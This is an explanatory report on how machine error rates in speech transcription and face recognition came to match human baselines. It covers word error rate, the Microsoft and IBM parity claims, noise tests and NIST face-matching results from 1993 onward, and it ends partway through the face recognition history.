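# Forecasting when machines match people at recognising speech, faces, handwriting and print

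## What does it mean for a machine to recognise speech, faces or writing as well as a person?

In automatic recognition, a computer program identifies the words or the person in a raw signal, such as a sound recording or a photograph. The best-known tasks are transcribing speech, matching faces, and reading handwriting and print. People do these things with little apparent effort, but for decades programs did them badly. *Benchmarking Human Performance for Continuous Speech Recognition* (Deshmukh, Duncan and colleagues, 1996) found that people transcribing news text read aloud made at most about a tenth as many errors as the best program of the day. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported that a Microsoft program made slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls.

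To say whether anyone could have forecast that date from earlier error rates, or from the growth of training data and computing power, we need to define "as well as a person". That definition is less settled than talk of "human parity" suggests.

### The four tasks

A speech transcription program receives a recording and returns the words spoken in it. The difficulty depends almost entirely on the recording. Many of the well-known comparisons with people use two collections of English telephone calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Xiong and colleagues found that the error rates of both the human transcribers and the program they tested were nearly twice as high on CallHome as on Switchboard.

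Face matching comes in two forms. In one-to-one verification, the program decides whether two images show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. In one-to-many search, it looks for a match to one image in a gallery of enrolled people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs long-standing public tests of face recognition, distinguishes two uses of search. After a crime, police can look through a ranked list of candidates and judge for themselves. At an aircraft boarding gate, a human is rarely there to step in, so the program must decide alone whether anyone in the gallery matches.

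Handwriting recognition takes an image of writing and returns the text. The task ranges from easy cases, such as a single digit in a box, to hard ones, such as a full page of joined script by an unfamiliar writer, where the program also has to find the lines and work out where each letter begins and ends. Optical character recognition (OCR) is the same task for printed text. Print is much easier to recognise because letters in a typeface repeat almost exactly, though stains or a complicated layout make it harder.

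### Counting the errors

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate (WER). A scoring program lines up the machine's output with a reference transcript, counts the words wrongly substituted (S), dropped (D) and inserted (I), and divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Suppose the reference reads "she left the keys on the kitchen table last night" and the machine returns "she left her keys on kitchen table late last night". The machine substituted "her" for the first "the", dropped the second "the" and inserted "late". Three errors in ten reference words give a word error rate (WER) of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, WER can exceed 100%.

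Word error rate (WER) gives every word the same weight, so a misheard "a" counts as much as a misheard surname. One slip can also count twice. A listener in the 1996 experiment wrote "the indexes averaged" for "the index has averaged", which scores as a substitution and a deletion. WER also depends on each team's scoring rules. In the IBM study *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) ignored punctuation, laughter and unfinished words when scoring. Stolcke and Droppo (2017) explain in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that the Microsoft team deleted every "uh" and "um" from its program's output because, under NIST's scoring rules, those could only add errors.

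For handwriting and print, researchers more often use the character error rate (CER), the same calculation with characters in place of words. CER is usually much lower than WER. If a program reads a line of ten five-letter words and gets one letter wrong in each of two words, its WER is 20% and its CER (leaving out the spaces) is 4%. A WER from one study therefore can't be compared with a CER from another.

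No single percentage can express a face recognition program's accuracy, as Patrick Grother, the NIST scientist who ran its face tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). The program computes a similarity score for each pair of images and declares a match when the score passes a threshold, so it can make two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold pushes the false match rate towards zero and the false non-match rate towards one. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) includes this trade-off alongside its results. Evaluators usually compare programs by their false non-match rates at a fixed false match rate, such as one in a thousand.

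Searching a gallery multiplies the chances of a false match. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* approximates the expected number of false positives as the number of searches times the false match rate times the size of the gallery. A program that wrongly accepts one pair in a million looks nearly perfect at verification, but when it searches a gallery of 100,000 people for somebody who is not in it, about one search in ten will return a stranger.

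### Which people, and how hard did they try?

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same test as the machine, under stated conditions. Testing a different group or changing the conditions changes the score, often by more than the difference between the machine's score and the people's.

People's scores vary with their skill. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports scores on one set of difficult photo pairs: 82% for students, 90% for forensic examiners and 97% for super-recognisers, who have an unusual natural gift for faces. (There were only seven super-recognisers, so their lead over the examiners could be chance.) A program scoring 92% on those pairs would be better than a student, about as good as an examiner and probably worse than a super-recogniser. The scores are also specific to that test, because test designers make the items hard on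 purpose. *Selecting police super-recognisers* describes how designers may use photographs of one person taken years apart, and how they use face recognition software to pick look-alikes for the non-matching pairs.

People's willingness to sound certain also affects how they compare with a machine. In *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) asked examiners and super-recognisers to rate pairs of faces on a seven-point scale from "different" to "same". Examiners used the whole scale, while super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident ends. Comparing people with a program at a fixed false match rate requires choosing a cut-off on that scale, and the same cut-off may not mean the same thing for both groups.

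The time and care a transcriber takes matter about as much as skill. The Linguistic Data Consortium, which publishes much of the speech data in this field, measured how much transcribers disagreed with one another on telephone speech. Stolcke and Droppo report disagreement of 4.1% to 4.5% for very careful, repeated transcription and 9.6% for quick transcription.

Checking also reduces human error. Deshmukh and colleagues gave every utterance to three untrained listeners who had no incentive to do well. On one of the two test sets, the listeners' overall error rate was 1.6% after spelling corrections, and a word-by-word vote among the three cut it to 0.4%. Most of the errors the vote removed came from inattention. However, in the rare cases where all three disagreed, the researchers used the version closest to the reference, and machines don't get that help.

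Microsoft and IBM showed how much these choices can change the human baseline on the same recordings. Microsoft added the test calls to a commercial transcription vendor's weekly workload without telling the vendor they were a test. One person transcribed the calls and a second corrected the transcripts. IBM's vendor knew about the experiment, picked transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three transcribers worked independently, spending 12 to 14 times the length of the audio on the first pass, and a senior colleague checked their work. IBM then reported the lowest of their three error rates on the test. The human error rate on CallHome was 11.3% with Microsoft's procedure and 6.8% with IBM's. Microsoft's program had an error rate of 11.0%, slightly below the first figure and well above the second.

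Stolcke and Droppo, who worked on the Microsoft system, accept that IBM made the more thorough attempt to find the limits of human accuracy. They reply that one could always add more transcribers, or let them confer, which leaves open "where to draw the line on human effort". They also note that Microsoft's transcribers heard only the short segments that the program received, while IBM's could apparently hear whole conversations. Both baselines seem defensible for different purposes. Microsoft's approximates what a customer gets from an ordinary transcription service, so it suits a forecast about replacing that service. IBM's is a fairer test of the claim that a machine can hear as well as a careful person.

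People write the reference transcript, following rules for hesitations, contractions and half-finished words. A transcriber who doesn't know the rules loses points even on words they heard correctly. Microsoft's transcribers had no special instructions, so the team tidied their transcripts afterwards by trial and error, which Stolcke and Droppo describe as cheating on the humans' behalf. Shared rules can raise agreement without anyone understanding the speech better. Some of the signal is also ambiguous, which leaves an error floor, the error that remains however good the recogniser is.

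Older human baselines often come without details of who was tested or how. For years researchers cited a human error rate of 4% on Switchboard, which Xiong and colleagues traced to a "personal communication". Newer reporting standards would rule that out. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), written for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how long they had. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) also covers how the testers made the human and machine conditions comparable. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the machine. That is a sensible default for general abilities, but for transcription it would replace professionals with people who have never done the job, and very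 likely make the date of "human level" earlier.

### Slow in points, fast as a ratio

Even with the human baseline settled, there are several ways to express the gap. Suppose people make 1% errors and a program's error rate falls from 4% to 2% in five years. The program now makes half as many mistakes, so whoever corrects its output has about half as many corrections to make. The same improvement looks smaller when expressed as accuracy, which has risen from 96% to 98%. The gap with people has shrunk from three percentage points to one, or, as a ratio, from four times the human error rate to twice.

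The choice of measure affects the forecast date as well as how fast progress looks. The program will reach 1% error in another two and a half years if error keeps falling by 0.4 percentage points a year, but in five years if error keeps halving every five years. Measuring the fall in percentage points makes progress look slower, even though it gives the earlier date.

Grace (2013) notes in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. Her example is machine translation, where gains in percentage accuracy had slowed, although a point gained at 90% accuracy arguably adds far more usefulness than a point gained at 30%. When error rates are in single digits, the ratio between them is usually more informative than the difference, because few percentage points of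 error remain to be removed.

### The chart with people at the top

Many readers know this subject from one chart, on which a line for each benchmark (a standard test with a fixed scoring method) climbs towards a horizontal line marked as human performance. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, drew the original to argue that programs now overtake people on new tests within a few years, where it used to take decades. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update by Kiela and three co-authors, gives the formula:

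$$\text{plotted value} = \frac{X - \text{Human}}{|\text{Start} - \text{Human}|}$$

Here X is the program's score, and Start is the best baseline result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. On this scale, the baseline scores −1 and people score 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses the same data but sets the baseline at −100. Adding 100 to each value there puts the baseline at 0 and people at 100 without changing the shape of any curve.

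The scaling lets very different tests share one pair of axes, but it hides the original error rates and makes the height of a line depend on how good the first program was. For example, a program might improve from 40% error to 8% on a test where people have 4% error. In terms of accuracy that is 60%, 92% and 96%, so the plotted value is −4/36, or about −0.11. The line has covered 89% of the distance to human performance, but the program still makes twice as many errors as people. If the first program had started at 10% error, the same 8% result would be plotted at −4/6, or about −0.67, only a third of the way up.

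A single figure for human performance doesn't show how skilled the people were, how much time they had or how their work was checked. On Switchboard, Microsoft's program had an error rate of 5.8%, which is slightly better than people if we use Microsoft's figure of 5.9% for human error, but worse if we use IBM's figure of 5.1%.

In the Our World in Data version, "handwriting recognition" means MNIST, a set of isolated handwritten digits, and "speech recognition" means Switchboard. No line covers face matching or printed pages, and the data stop in 2023. Kiela and colleagues warned that "human performance" rests on narrow criteria, and that programs above the human line still failed on simple examples chosen to challenge them. Grace expected that progress on a well-defined test would tend to overstate the progress people care about, because it is easier to measure speech recognition in particular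 circumstances than to measure how many circumstances it works in. Once a line flattens, the leading programs' scores become nearly identical, so the test is no longer useful for ranking them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) examines this problem across many benchmarks.

### What goes into a forecast

Forecasts of when a machine will reach a stated baseline draw on four kinds of evidence. The simplest is the trend in error rates over time, which forecasters extend into the future. The second is how error changes with the amount of training material, which they combine with an estimate of when enough material will exist. The third is the trend in computing, which they use to estimate when hardware and better software will supply the calculation the task needs. The fourth is expert judgement. Grace's survey contains some of each, including NIST's record of speech error rates, curves of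 error against hours of training speech, and estimates of how much progress came from hardware. It also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought in 2012 that the best software for most vision and language tasks tended to level off considerably below human ability, with important exceptions.

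## How fast did the gap close in speech?

In the mid-1990s, programs typically made about ten times as many errors as people when transcribing speech. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) collected the lowest published error rates for machines and for people on six sets of English recordings, ranging from spoken digits to telephone conversations.

The gap varied widely between tasks. On strings of spoken digits, the best program got 0.72% wrong and listeners about 0.009%, a ratio of 80. The human figure is an estimate, because three people heard only the 70 strings that somebody had misheard in an earlier, degraded version, and the calculation counts the rest as correct. On letters of the alphabet, the error rates were 5% for machines and 1.6% for people, although the people heard a harder version in which the letters ran together. On Resource Management, a set of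 spoken queries to a naval database with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the best program had a word error rate (WER) of 3.6%, while the single listener tested missed 3 words out of 2,561, or 0.12%. On the Switchboard telephone calls between strangers, WER was 43% for a good program and about 4% for human transcribers.

Programs of the time relied heavily on information about which words were likely to follow others. On Resource Management they used a grammar that listed the permitted pairs of words, and without it the error rate rose from 3.6% to 17%. In the closest human equivalent, listening to nonsense sentences where context doesn't help, people had an error rate of only 2%. Lippmann concluded that people were much better than the programs at identifying the sounds themselves.

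Programs also made many more errors when there was noise, a poorer microphone or casual speech. In one experiment, researchers added the noise of a car travelling at about 60 miles per hour to sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. At the loudest setting, people had an error rate of about 1%, while the program's was 12.8% after it adjusted to the noise and above 40% without the adjustment. Replacing a good close-talking microphone with a cheap desk microphone raised the best program's WER from 6.6% to about 24%, while that of a committee of three listeners rose from about 0.4% to 0.8%. When speakers held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud, a program's error rate was 52.6% on the conversation and 28.8% on the reading.

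"Ten times" is therefore a rough summary, and the figures behind it are biased in both directions. Lippmann took the best program for each test, which favours the machines, since no single program could have produced all of those scores. The human scores were also improved by correcting people's spelling or taking a majority vote, each of which could halve the error rate.

*Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance* (van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken, 1995) reports a smaller gap on 80 newspaper sentences read by British and American speakers. Native listeners had an error rate of 2.6%, while three programs averaged 12.6%, about five times as high. Lippmann adds that a fourth program, built for American speech, had an error rate of 5.2% on the 40 American sentences. Ten Dutch listeners had an error rate of 7.4% on the full set, so the best program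 of 1995 may already have matched a foreign listener on clearly read American English.

### Government tests and the slow 2000s

The US defence research agency DARPA paid for much of the recorded speech in this field, and NIST ran public tests in which competing teams transcribed the same recordings. Once programs did well on one kind of speech, the tests moved to a harder kind. On the Resource Management test, the error rate fell from about 20% to 3.6% in roughly four years, halving about every 20 months. Newspaper text came next, then broadcast news, then telephone conversation, and each new test began with a high error rate.

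*1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. Among programs that had to finish within ten times the length of the audio, the lowest error rate was 16.1%, so some of the leading systems' accuracy came from very long computation.

Telephone conversation was far harder to recognise. An early program that was among the best on newspaper text had an error rate of about 67% on Switchboard calls. In the autumn 1997 tests, the lowest error rate among six teams was 35.1% on a second Switchboard collection and 53.7% on CallHome, the calls between friends and relatives. ISIP, a speech research institute at Mississippi State University, published the results.

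Because the tests kept changing, no single curve covers the whole history. Switchboard comes closest. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives 43% for 1995, 19.3% for a Cambridge University program in 2000, and 8.0% for IBM's own program in 2015. Microsoft reached 5.1% in August 2017. Between the first two dates, error halved about every four years. Between 2000 and 2015 it halved about every twelve years, and in the last two years at a rate of about one halving every three and a half years. (The first of these rates is the least certain, because the 1995 figure comes from a different sample of calls.)

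Progress in the 2000s was even slower than the fifteen-year average. Saon and colleagues at IBM wrote in 2017 that error rates had been 14% "just a few years ago". If so, nearly two-thirds of the proportional fall between 2000 and 2015 came in the last few years of that period.

Official test results also become sparse. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a series of tests that began in April 2002 and included broadcast news and telephone speech. By 2017, according to Saon and colleagues, nobody had used the telephone test sets from 2002 to 2004 for more than a decade. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the recent Switchboard trend would have expected human-level error much later than it came, while one who started from the 1990s trend would have expected it sooner.

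### What deep learning changed

*A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, by Huang, Baker and Reddy, describes the design that most speech programs shared before about 2010. Every 10 milliseconds the program took a slice of sound about 25 milliseconds long and reduced it to a short list of numbers that summarised its frequencies. An acoustic model then scored how well those numbers fitted each possible speech sound. A language model, which engineers built by counting short runs of words in a large body of text, scored how likely each word was to follow the ones before it. A search procedure then looked for the sequence of words with the best combined score.

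The acoustic model in these programs was usually a Gaussian mixture, which represents each speech sound as a few bell-shaped clusters of typical values. Around 2010, researchers began to replace it with a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable connections that learns from labelled examples. The rest of the design could stay the same, so decades of earlier engineering remained useful. A network could also learn from a less processed description of the sound, which kept information that the older methods discarded. Later, researchers improved the language model with recurrent networks, which carry information forward from earlier words.

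This change improved the identification of sounds, which Lippmann had found to be the weakest part of the program. According to IBM's 2015 paper, several groups could by then easily reach error rates of 12% to 14% on Switchboard with much simpler systems than before. IBM reached 8.0% with further additions, including neural language models.

Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, attributes the gains of the 2010s to very large collections of transcribed speech, faster graphics processors and better learning methods. All three improved over the same years, so the error record alone can't show how much each contributed.

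The leading programs of this period were also combinations of several systems. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 6.9% on Switchboard for the best single system and 6.2% for a combination. Stolcke and Droppo explain that in the improved version a month later, the individual systems had error rates between 6.4% and 7.7%, and only the combination reached 5.8%. None of the individual systems was as accurate as Microsoft's human transcribers.

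### The parity claims of 2016 and 2017

Microsoft announced "human parity" in October 2016. The test used telephone calls that NIST had chosen in 2000, with 40 speakers from Switchboard and 40 from CallHome. Microsoft's program had a word error rate of 5.8% on Switchboard, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers, and it also did slightly better than they did on CallHome.

The Switchboard margin is tiny. A tenth of a percentage point is about 20 of the approximately 21,400 words in that part of the test. Stolcke and Droppo found no statistically significant difference between the program and the people, which supports calling the result a tie rather than a win for the program.

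IBM responded in March 2017 with a program that had lower error rates than Microsoft's. Saon and colleagues reported 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, but their human baseline, set by their best transcriber, was lower still at 5.1% and 6.8%. They judged parity attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

Choosing the best transcriber as the benchmark matters on Switchboard. After checking, IBM's three transcribers had error rates of 5.1%, 5.2% and 5.6%, and the program was already slightly more accurate than the third. The choice matters much less on CallHome, where even the least accurate transcriber had an error rate of 8.7% before any checking, compared with the program's 10.3%.

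*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, August 2017) reported a machine error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. IBM's figure for human error is also 5.1%, so the two are easy to confuse.

The human figure moved mainly because IBM's transcribers took more care and left out fewer words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers omitted the word "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Saon and colleagues attribute the gap between the two human figures for CallHome to such omissions. Someone transcribing in bulk has little reason to replay mumbled speech to recover an "I" that doesn't affect the meaning.

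Lippmann describes the older 4% figure for Switchboard as the average error in transcripts by court reporters and temporary employees, which linguists and speech scientists then checked by listening repeatedly, looking at the sound waves and voting on difficult passages. Those transcripts covered a different sample of calls from the 2000 test, so the 4% is not evidence that people could have done equally well on that test.

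Microsoft softened its claim in the journal version of its paper. The new title was *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and the summary now referred to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription", which is a fair description of what the team measured.

### Why parity on one test was not parity

One objection, raised by Saon and colleagues, was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. They added that their own acoustic models were very good at memorising individual speech patterns. A human transcriber would not have this advantage.

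Stolcke and Droppo tested whether their program had memorised voices by looking at the four speakers who were new to it. Its error rate was 7.5% on those four and 5.9% on the others. Human transcribers, who had studied none of the speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four seem to have been harder to understand. The check is weak with so few speakers, but it makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for most of the program's success.

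A second worry was that equal error rates can hide different errors. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, reanalysed Microsoft's human and machine transcripts. They couldn't reproduce the published error rates, probably because they standardised the text differently. On Switchboard, they found error rates of 6.9% for the program and 7.0% for people, which was still nearly a tie.

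When people made errors, they mostly left words out, especially fillers such as "um" and acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", while the program more often wrote the wrong word. On CallHome the program omitted 49% fewer words than people did, but it was 80% more likely to misrecognise a content word, such as a noun or a main verb. WER weights all words equally, so the human transcripts were probably more useful than the program's despite the tie.

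These differences are hard to see in a single sentence. At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of transcripts of the same utterance and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. One difference was clear in the totals, however. On CallHome, the program mistook a hesitation ("uh") for an acknowledgement ("uh-huh") 45 times, while the transcribers did so 5 times. The two sound similar, but people say "uh" to keep their turn and "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on.

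The reference transcript was another difficulty. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that conversational speech has no objective ground truth apart from what human transcribers write down.

For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) paid a professional linguist to correct the Switchboard reference transcripts. Most of the changes undid a quirk of the scoring software, which had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. They also stopped penalising programs for their treatment of hesitations and "uh-huh". After these changes, the error rate of a research program from IBM was 2.3%, down from the published 4.3%. The two best human transcription services scored 4.33% and 4.84%.

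On this evidence the program made about half as many errors as paid professionals. It had some advantage because it received the recordings already cut into utterances, while the people worked from whole conversations. For three commercial programs tested both ways, receiving the recordings already cut lowered the error rate by between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points, less than the two-point lead of IBM's program. IBM had also tuned its program on the test set, so its lead would be smaller on fresh calls. However, the linguist correcting the references could consult the human services' transcripts but not the output of any program, so any bias in the corrections should favour the people.

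The commercial results are more relevant to anyone buying transcripts. Without the pre-cut recordings, Microsoft's public service had an error rate of 4.50%, between those of the two good human services. It cost about 3 cents a minute, while they cost $1.25 and $2.75. Two other human services had error rates of 12% to 13%, mostly because they left words out. About 97% of the words they did write were correct.

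These results don't show how well programs work outside Switchboard. Mansfield and colleagues note that the standard telephone collections are not noisy and don't represent the current US population. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues (2021) write in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* that programs with impressive test results often perform poorly when they are used for something else. In 2017, for example, IBM's program made 1.1 times as many errors as the company's best transcriber on Switchboard, but 1.5 times as many on CallHome.

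### Listening in noise

People kept their advantage for longer in noise. Meyer (2013), in *What's the difference?*, played strings of digits to ten listeners, five American and five German, over background sounds such as traffic, a railway station and many people talking at once. He compared the listeners with the test's standard recogniser, whose design predates deep learning.

The ratio of machine to human error was a poor summary because it depended so strongly on the noise level. Engineers express that level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 0 dB the speech and the noise are equally powerful, and each additional 10 dB makes the speech ten times as powerful relative to the noise. When trained on noisy speech, the program made 4 times as many errors as people at −5 dB, 13 times as many at 0 dB and 35 times as many at 5 dB. The ratio grew as the noise fell because people made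 almost no errors in the quieter conditions.

Meyer therefore asked how much cleaner the sound had to be before the program did as well as people. He compared the noise levels at which each got half the words right:

- For people this was about −10 dB, a figure he partly extrapolated from an earlier study.
- For the program trained on a mixture of clean and noisy speech, it was about 0 dB, a gap of 10 dB.
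- For the same program trained only on clean speech, it was 11 dB, a gap of 21 dB.

The speech had to be ten times more powerful relative to the noise in the better case and more than a hundred times more powerful in the worse one. Newer ways of describing the sound, partly modelled on the ear, cut the gap to about 6 dB.

About a decade later the gap had closed in some conditions. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, a University of Zurich news article, describes a 2024 study by Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff. They compared native British English listeners with two families of neural network programs, wav2vec 2.0 from Meta and Whisper from OpenAI. The test sentences gave few clues to the next word. Some speakers wore a cotton face mask, and the background was either steady noise or the sound of a pub.

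Listeners still did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the default Whisper model. The largest version, Whisper large-v3, was trained on more than 500 years of audio. It significantly outperformed the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where it matched them.

The programs also failed differently from people. When listeners missed something, they tended to write down a fragment of the sentence. In the hardest conditions, wav2vec 2.0 often produced gibberish, while Whisper tended to substitute a fluent but completely wrong phrase. Whisper's lower error rate may therefore overstate its advantage for someone who has to rely on the transcript, because a reader can see that a fragment is incomplete but can't tell from the text that a fluent phrase is wrong.

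Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* is slightly less favourable, reporting that modern programs ranged from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners. Together with the Zurich result, this suggests that the best programs are now close to ordinary listeners in noise, and that the choice of program matters a good deal. The improvement since 2013 is harder to quantify because Meyer used digits and Patman and Chodroff used whole sentences.

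### English transcription in 2026

LibriSpeech, the most familiar test for clear, read English, consists of about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings, with an easier "clean" test set and a harder "other" set. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), an unofficial tracker updated in April, reports error rates for strong programs below 2% on "clean" and below 4% on "other". It describes both sets as effectively saturated, meaning they no longer separate the leading programs.

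The usual figures for human accuracy on LibriSpeech are about a decade old. They come from the work on Deep Speech 2, an early neural network program that its makers claimed was competitive with human transcribers on read English. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* gives 5.8% as the lowest human error rate in this line of research, for both read and spontaneous speech. Today's programs have about a third of that error rate on LibriSpeech's clean set.

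That probably exaggerates the programs' lead. In the 1990s, native listeners had an error rate of 2.6% on read newspaper sentences in van Leeuwen's experiment, and about 1% in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiment after spelling corrections, even with car noise in the background. Audiobooks may be harder than newspaper text because of their unfamiliar names and older vocabulary, but a human error rate of 5.8% on clear recordings seems to reflect limited effort more than the limits of hearing. If careful listeners could reach 2% on LibriSpeech, the best programs would be roughly level with them.

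Hannun wrote in 2021 that programs had passed the human scores on LibriSpeech and Switchboard years earlier, but that people still understood speech better in most settings. Later results in noise weaken the claim about people's advantage for native speakers of mainstream English. They don't settle the question for family conversation. In the last careful comparison of that kind of speech, on CallHome in 2017, people did much better than programs.

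The table gives the main comparisons and the ratio of machine to human error in each. Each human figure comes from a different group working under different conditions, so the fall in the ratio partly reflects changes in the human baseline.

| Date | Test | Machine error | Human error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Resource Management | 3.6% | 0.12% (one listener) | 30 |
| 1994 | Digit strings (whole strings wrong) | 0.72% | 0.009% | 80 |
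| 1995 | Newspaper sentences in loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% | about 13 |
| 1995 | Switchboard | 43% | about 4% | about 11 |
| 2016 | Switchboard, routine transcription | 5.8% | 5.9% | 0.98 |
| March 2017 | Switchboard, best of three transcribers | 5.5% | 5.1% | 1.1 |
| March 2017 | CallHome, best of three transcribers | 10.3% | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| 2022 | Switchboard, corrected references | 2.3% | 4.3% | 0.53 |
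| 2026 | LibriSpeech clean, human figure from the 2010s | under 2% | 5.8% | under 0.35 |

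## How fast did the gap close in face recognition?

During the 2000s, while accuracy on telephone speech improved slowly, face recognition programs cut their error rate on one set of photographs from 20% to 0.3%. Each figure is a leading program's false non-match rate at a false match rate of one in a thousand. *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010* (Grother, Quinn and Phillips, 2011) places these results in a series of US government tests that began in 1993.

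| Year | Photographs | Program | False non-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | FERET laboratory portraits | Eigenfaces, partly automatic | 79% |
| 1997 | The same FERET portraits | University of Southern California | 54% |
| 2002 | US visa photographs | Leading commercial program | 20% |
| 2006 | The same visa photographs | Toshiba | 2.6% |
| 2006 | High-resolution laboratory portraits | Neven Vision | 0.8% |
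| 2010 | The same visa photographs | NEC | 0.3% |

Researchers later reconstructed the 1993 figure by running an early method called eigenfaces on photographs from FERET, a government research programme that began that year. The method treats each photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses and finds the main ways in which faces differ from the average face. It then describes each new face by how much it differs from the average in each of those ways, and compares the descriptions. Someone had to mark the position of the eyes first, and even then the method rejected about four in five pairs of photographs of the same person taken on different days. By 1997 a fully automatic program had cut the error by about a third on the same portraits.

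Figures from Grother and colleagues show that the error rate fell by a factor of about 260 from 1993 to 2010. They describe this as roughly three orders of magnitude, but it is closer to two and a half.

### Did the photographs get easier?

The step from 1997 to 2002 is the least reliable part of the series because the test moved from laboratory portraits to visa photographs. Grother and colleagues argue that the two sets are comparable, since both have low resolution and one baseline program scored similarly on both. This is reasonable, but the score comparison relies on only that program.

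The fall from 2002 to 2010 is much firmer evidence. NIST used the same visa photographs in the same way each time. There were 72,000 same-person comparisons, so an error rate of 0.3% means roughly 200 failures. Error on this set halved about every 16 months. Better cameras can't explain any of this improvement, because the photographs all dated from about 1996 to 2002.

Most of the photographs measured only 300 by 252 pixels, heavy compression had removed detail, and some faces looked distorted because the camera was too close. But the applicants cooperated, and an official accepted or rejected each picture. The set included only adults with at least three photographs on file, which skewed it towards young men.

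Image quality also made a large difference. The 0.8% error rate in 2006 came from portraits taken under controlled lighting at the University of Notre Dame. It was less than a third of that year's error rate on visa photographs, although the two results came from different programs.

Police photographs were harder to match, because people under arrest often don't face the camera or keep a neutral expression. In 2010 NIST searched for people in a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots. The best program put the right person first in 92% of searches and among the first 50 candidates in 97%. For most programs, the false non-match rate on police photographs roughly doubled as the time between two photographs of the same person grew to eight years, the longest gap NIST could measure.

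Those percentages are for searches where the person is in the gallery. Phillips, Grother and Micheals (2011), in *Evaluation Methods in Face Recognition*, contrast the question "whose face is this?" with the more general "do we know this face?", where the program must also return no candidates for people who aren't in the gallery. When NIST set the threshold to allow an average of one false candidate per ten searches, the best success rate in the mugshot gallery fell to 85%.

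All of these tests used stored images. Phillips et al. (2009) call this kind of test a technology evaluation and distinguish it from a scenario evaluation, which measures a whole prototype system. A passport gate can be less accurate than its program was on stored images if the camera is badly placed, or more accurate if travellers can try again.

The rate of progress also depended on spending. Grace notes that annual US Defense Department funding for biometrics, which covers fingerprints and other identifiers as well as faces, roughly doubled from $377 million to $770 million between fiscal years 2007 and 2011. Anyone who made a forecast by extending the 2002–2010 trend would have implicitly assumed that similar funding would continue.

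### After deep networks arrived

Deep learning took over image recognition after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used it to set a new record in the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, according to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. A face recognition network still turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares the lists, as eigenfaces did, but it arrives at the numbers differently. Developers show the network many photographs of each of thousands of people and adjust its connections until pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The network therefore learns to ignore changes in lighting or expression, which often made eigenfaces treat pictures of one person as pictures of different people.

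In NIST's large search tests, the best programs failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and about 0.2% in 2018, according to its announcement of the 2018 results. NIST attributed this twentyfold improvement to convolutional neural networks, the type of deep network most used for images. Grother and Ngan (2014) tested programs on mugshots, visa photographs and poor webcam pictures taken during detention. The next major round, in 2018, was much larger, with 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people in its main dataset.

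The share of searches that failed fell from 8% in the 2010 mugshot test to 4% in 2014, which suggests only modest progress just before the switch to deep networks. The visa series, however, had improved about eightfold in each four-year period without them. So rapid progress in face recognition began before deep learning, which seems to have extended it to photographs that older methods struggled with.

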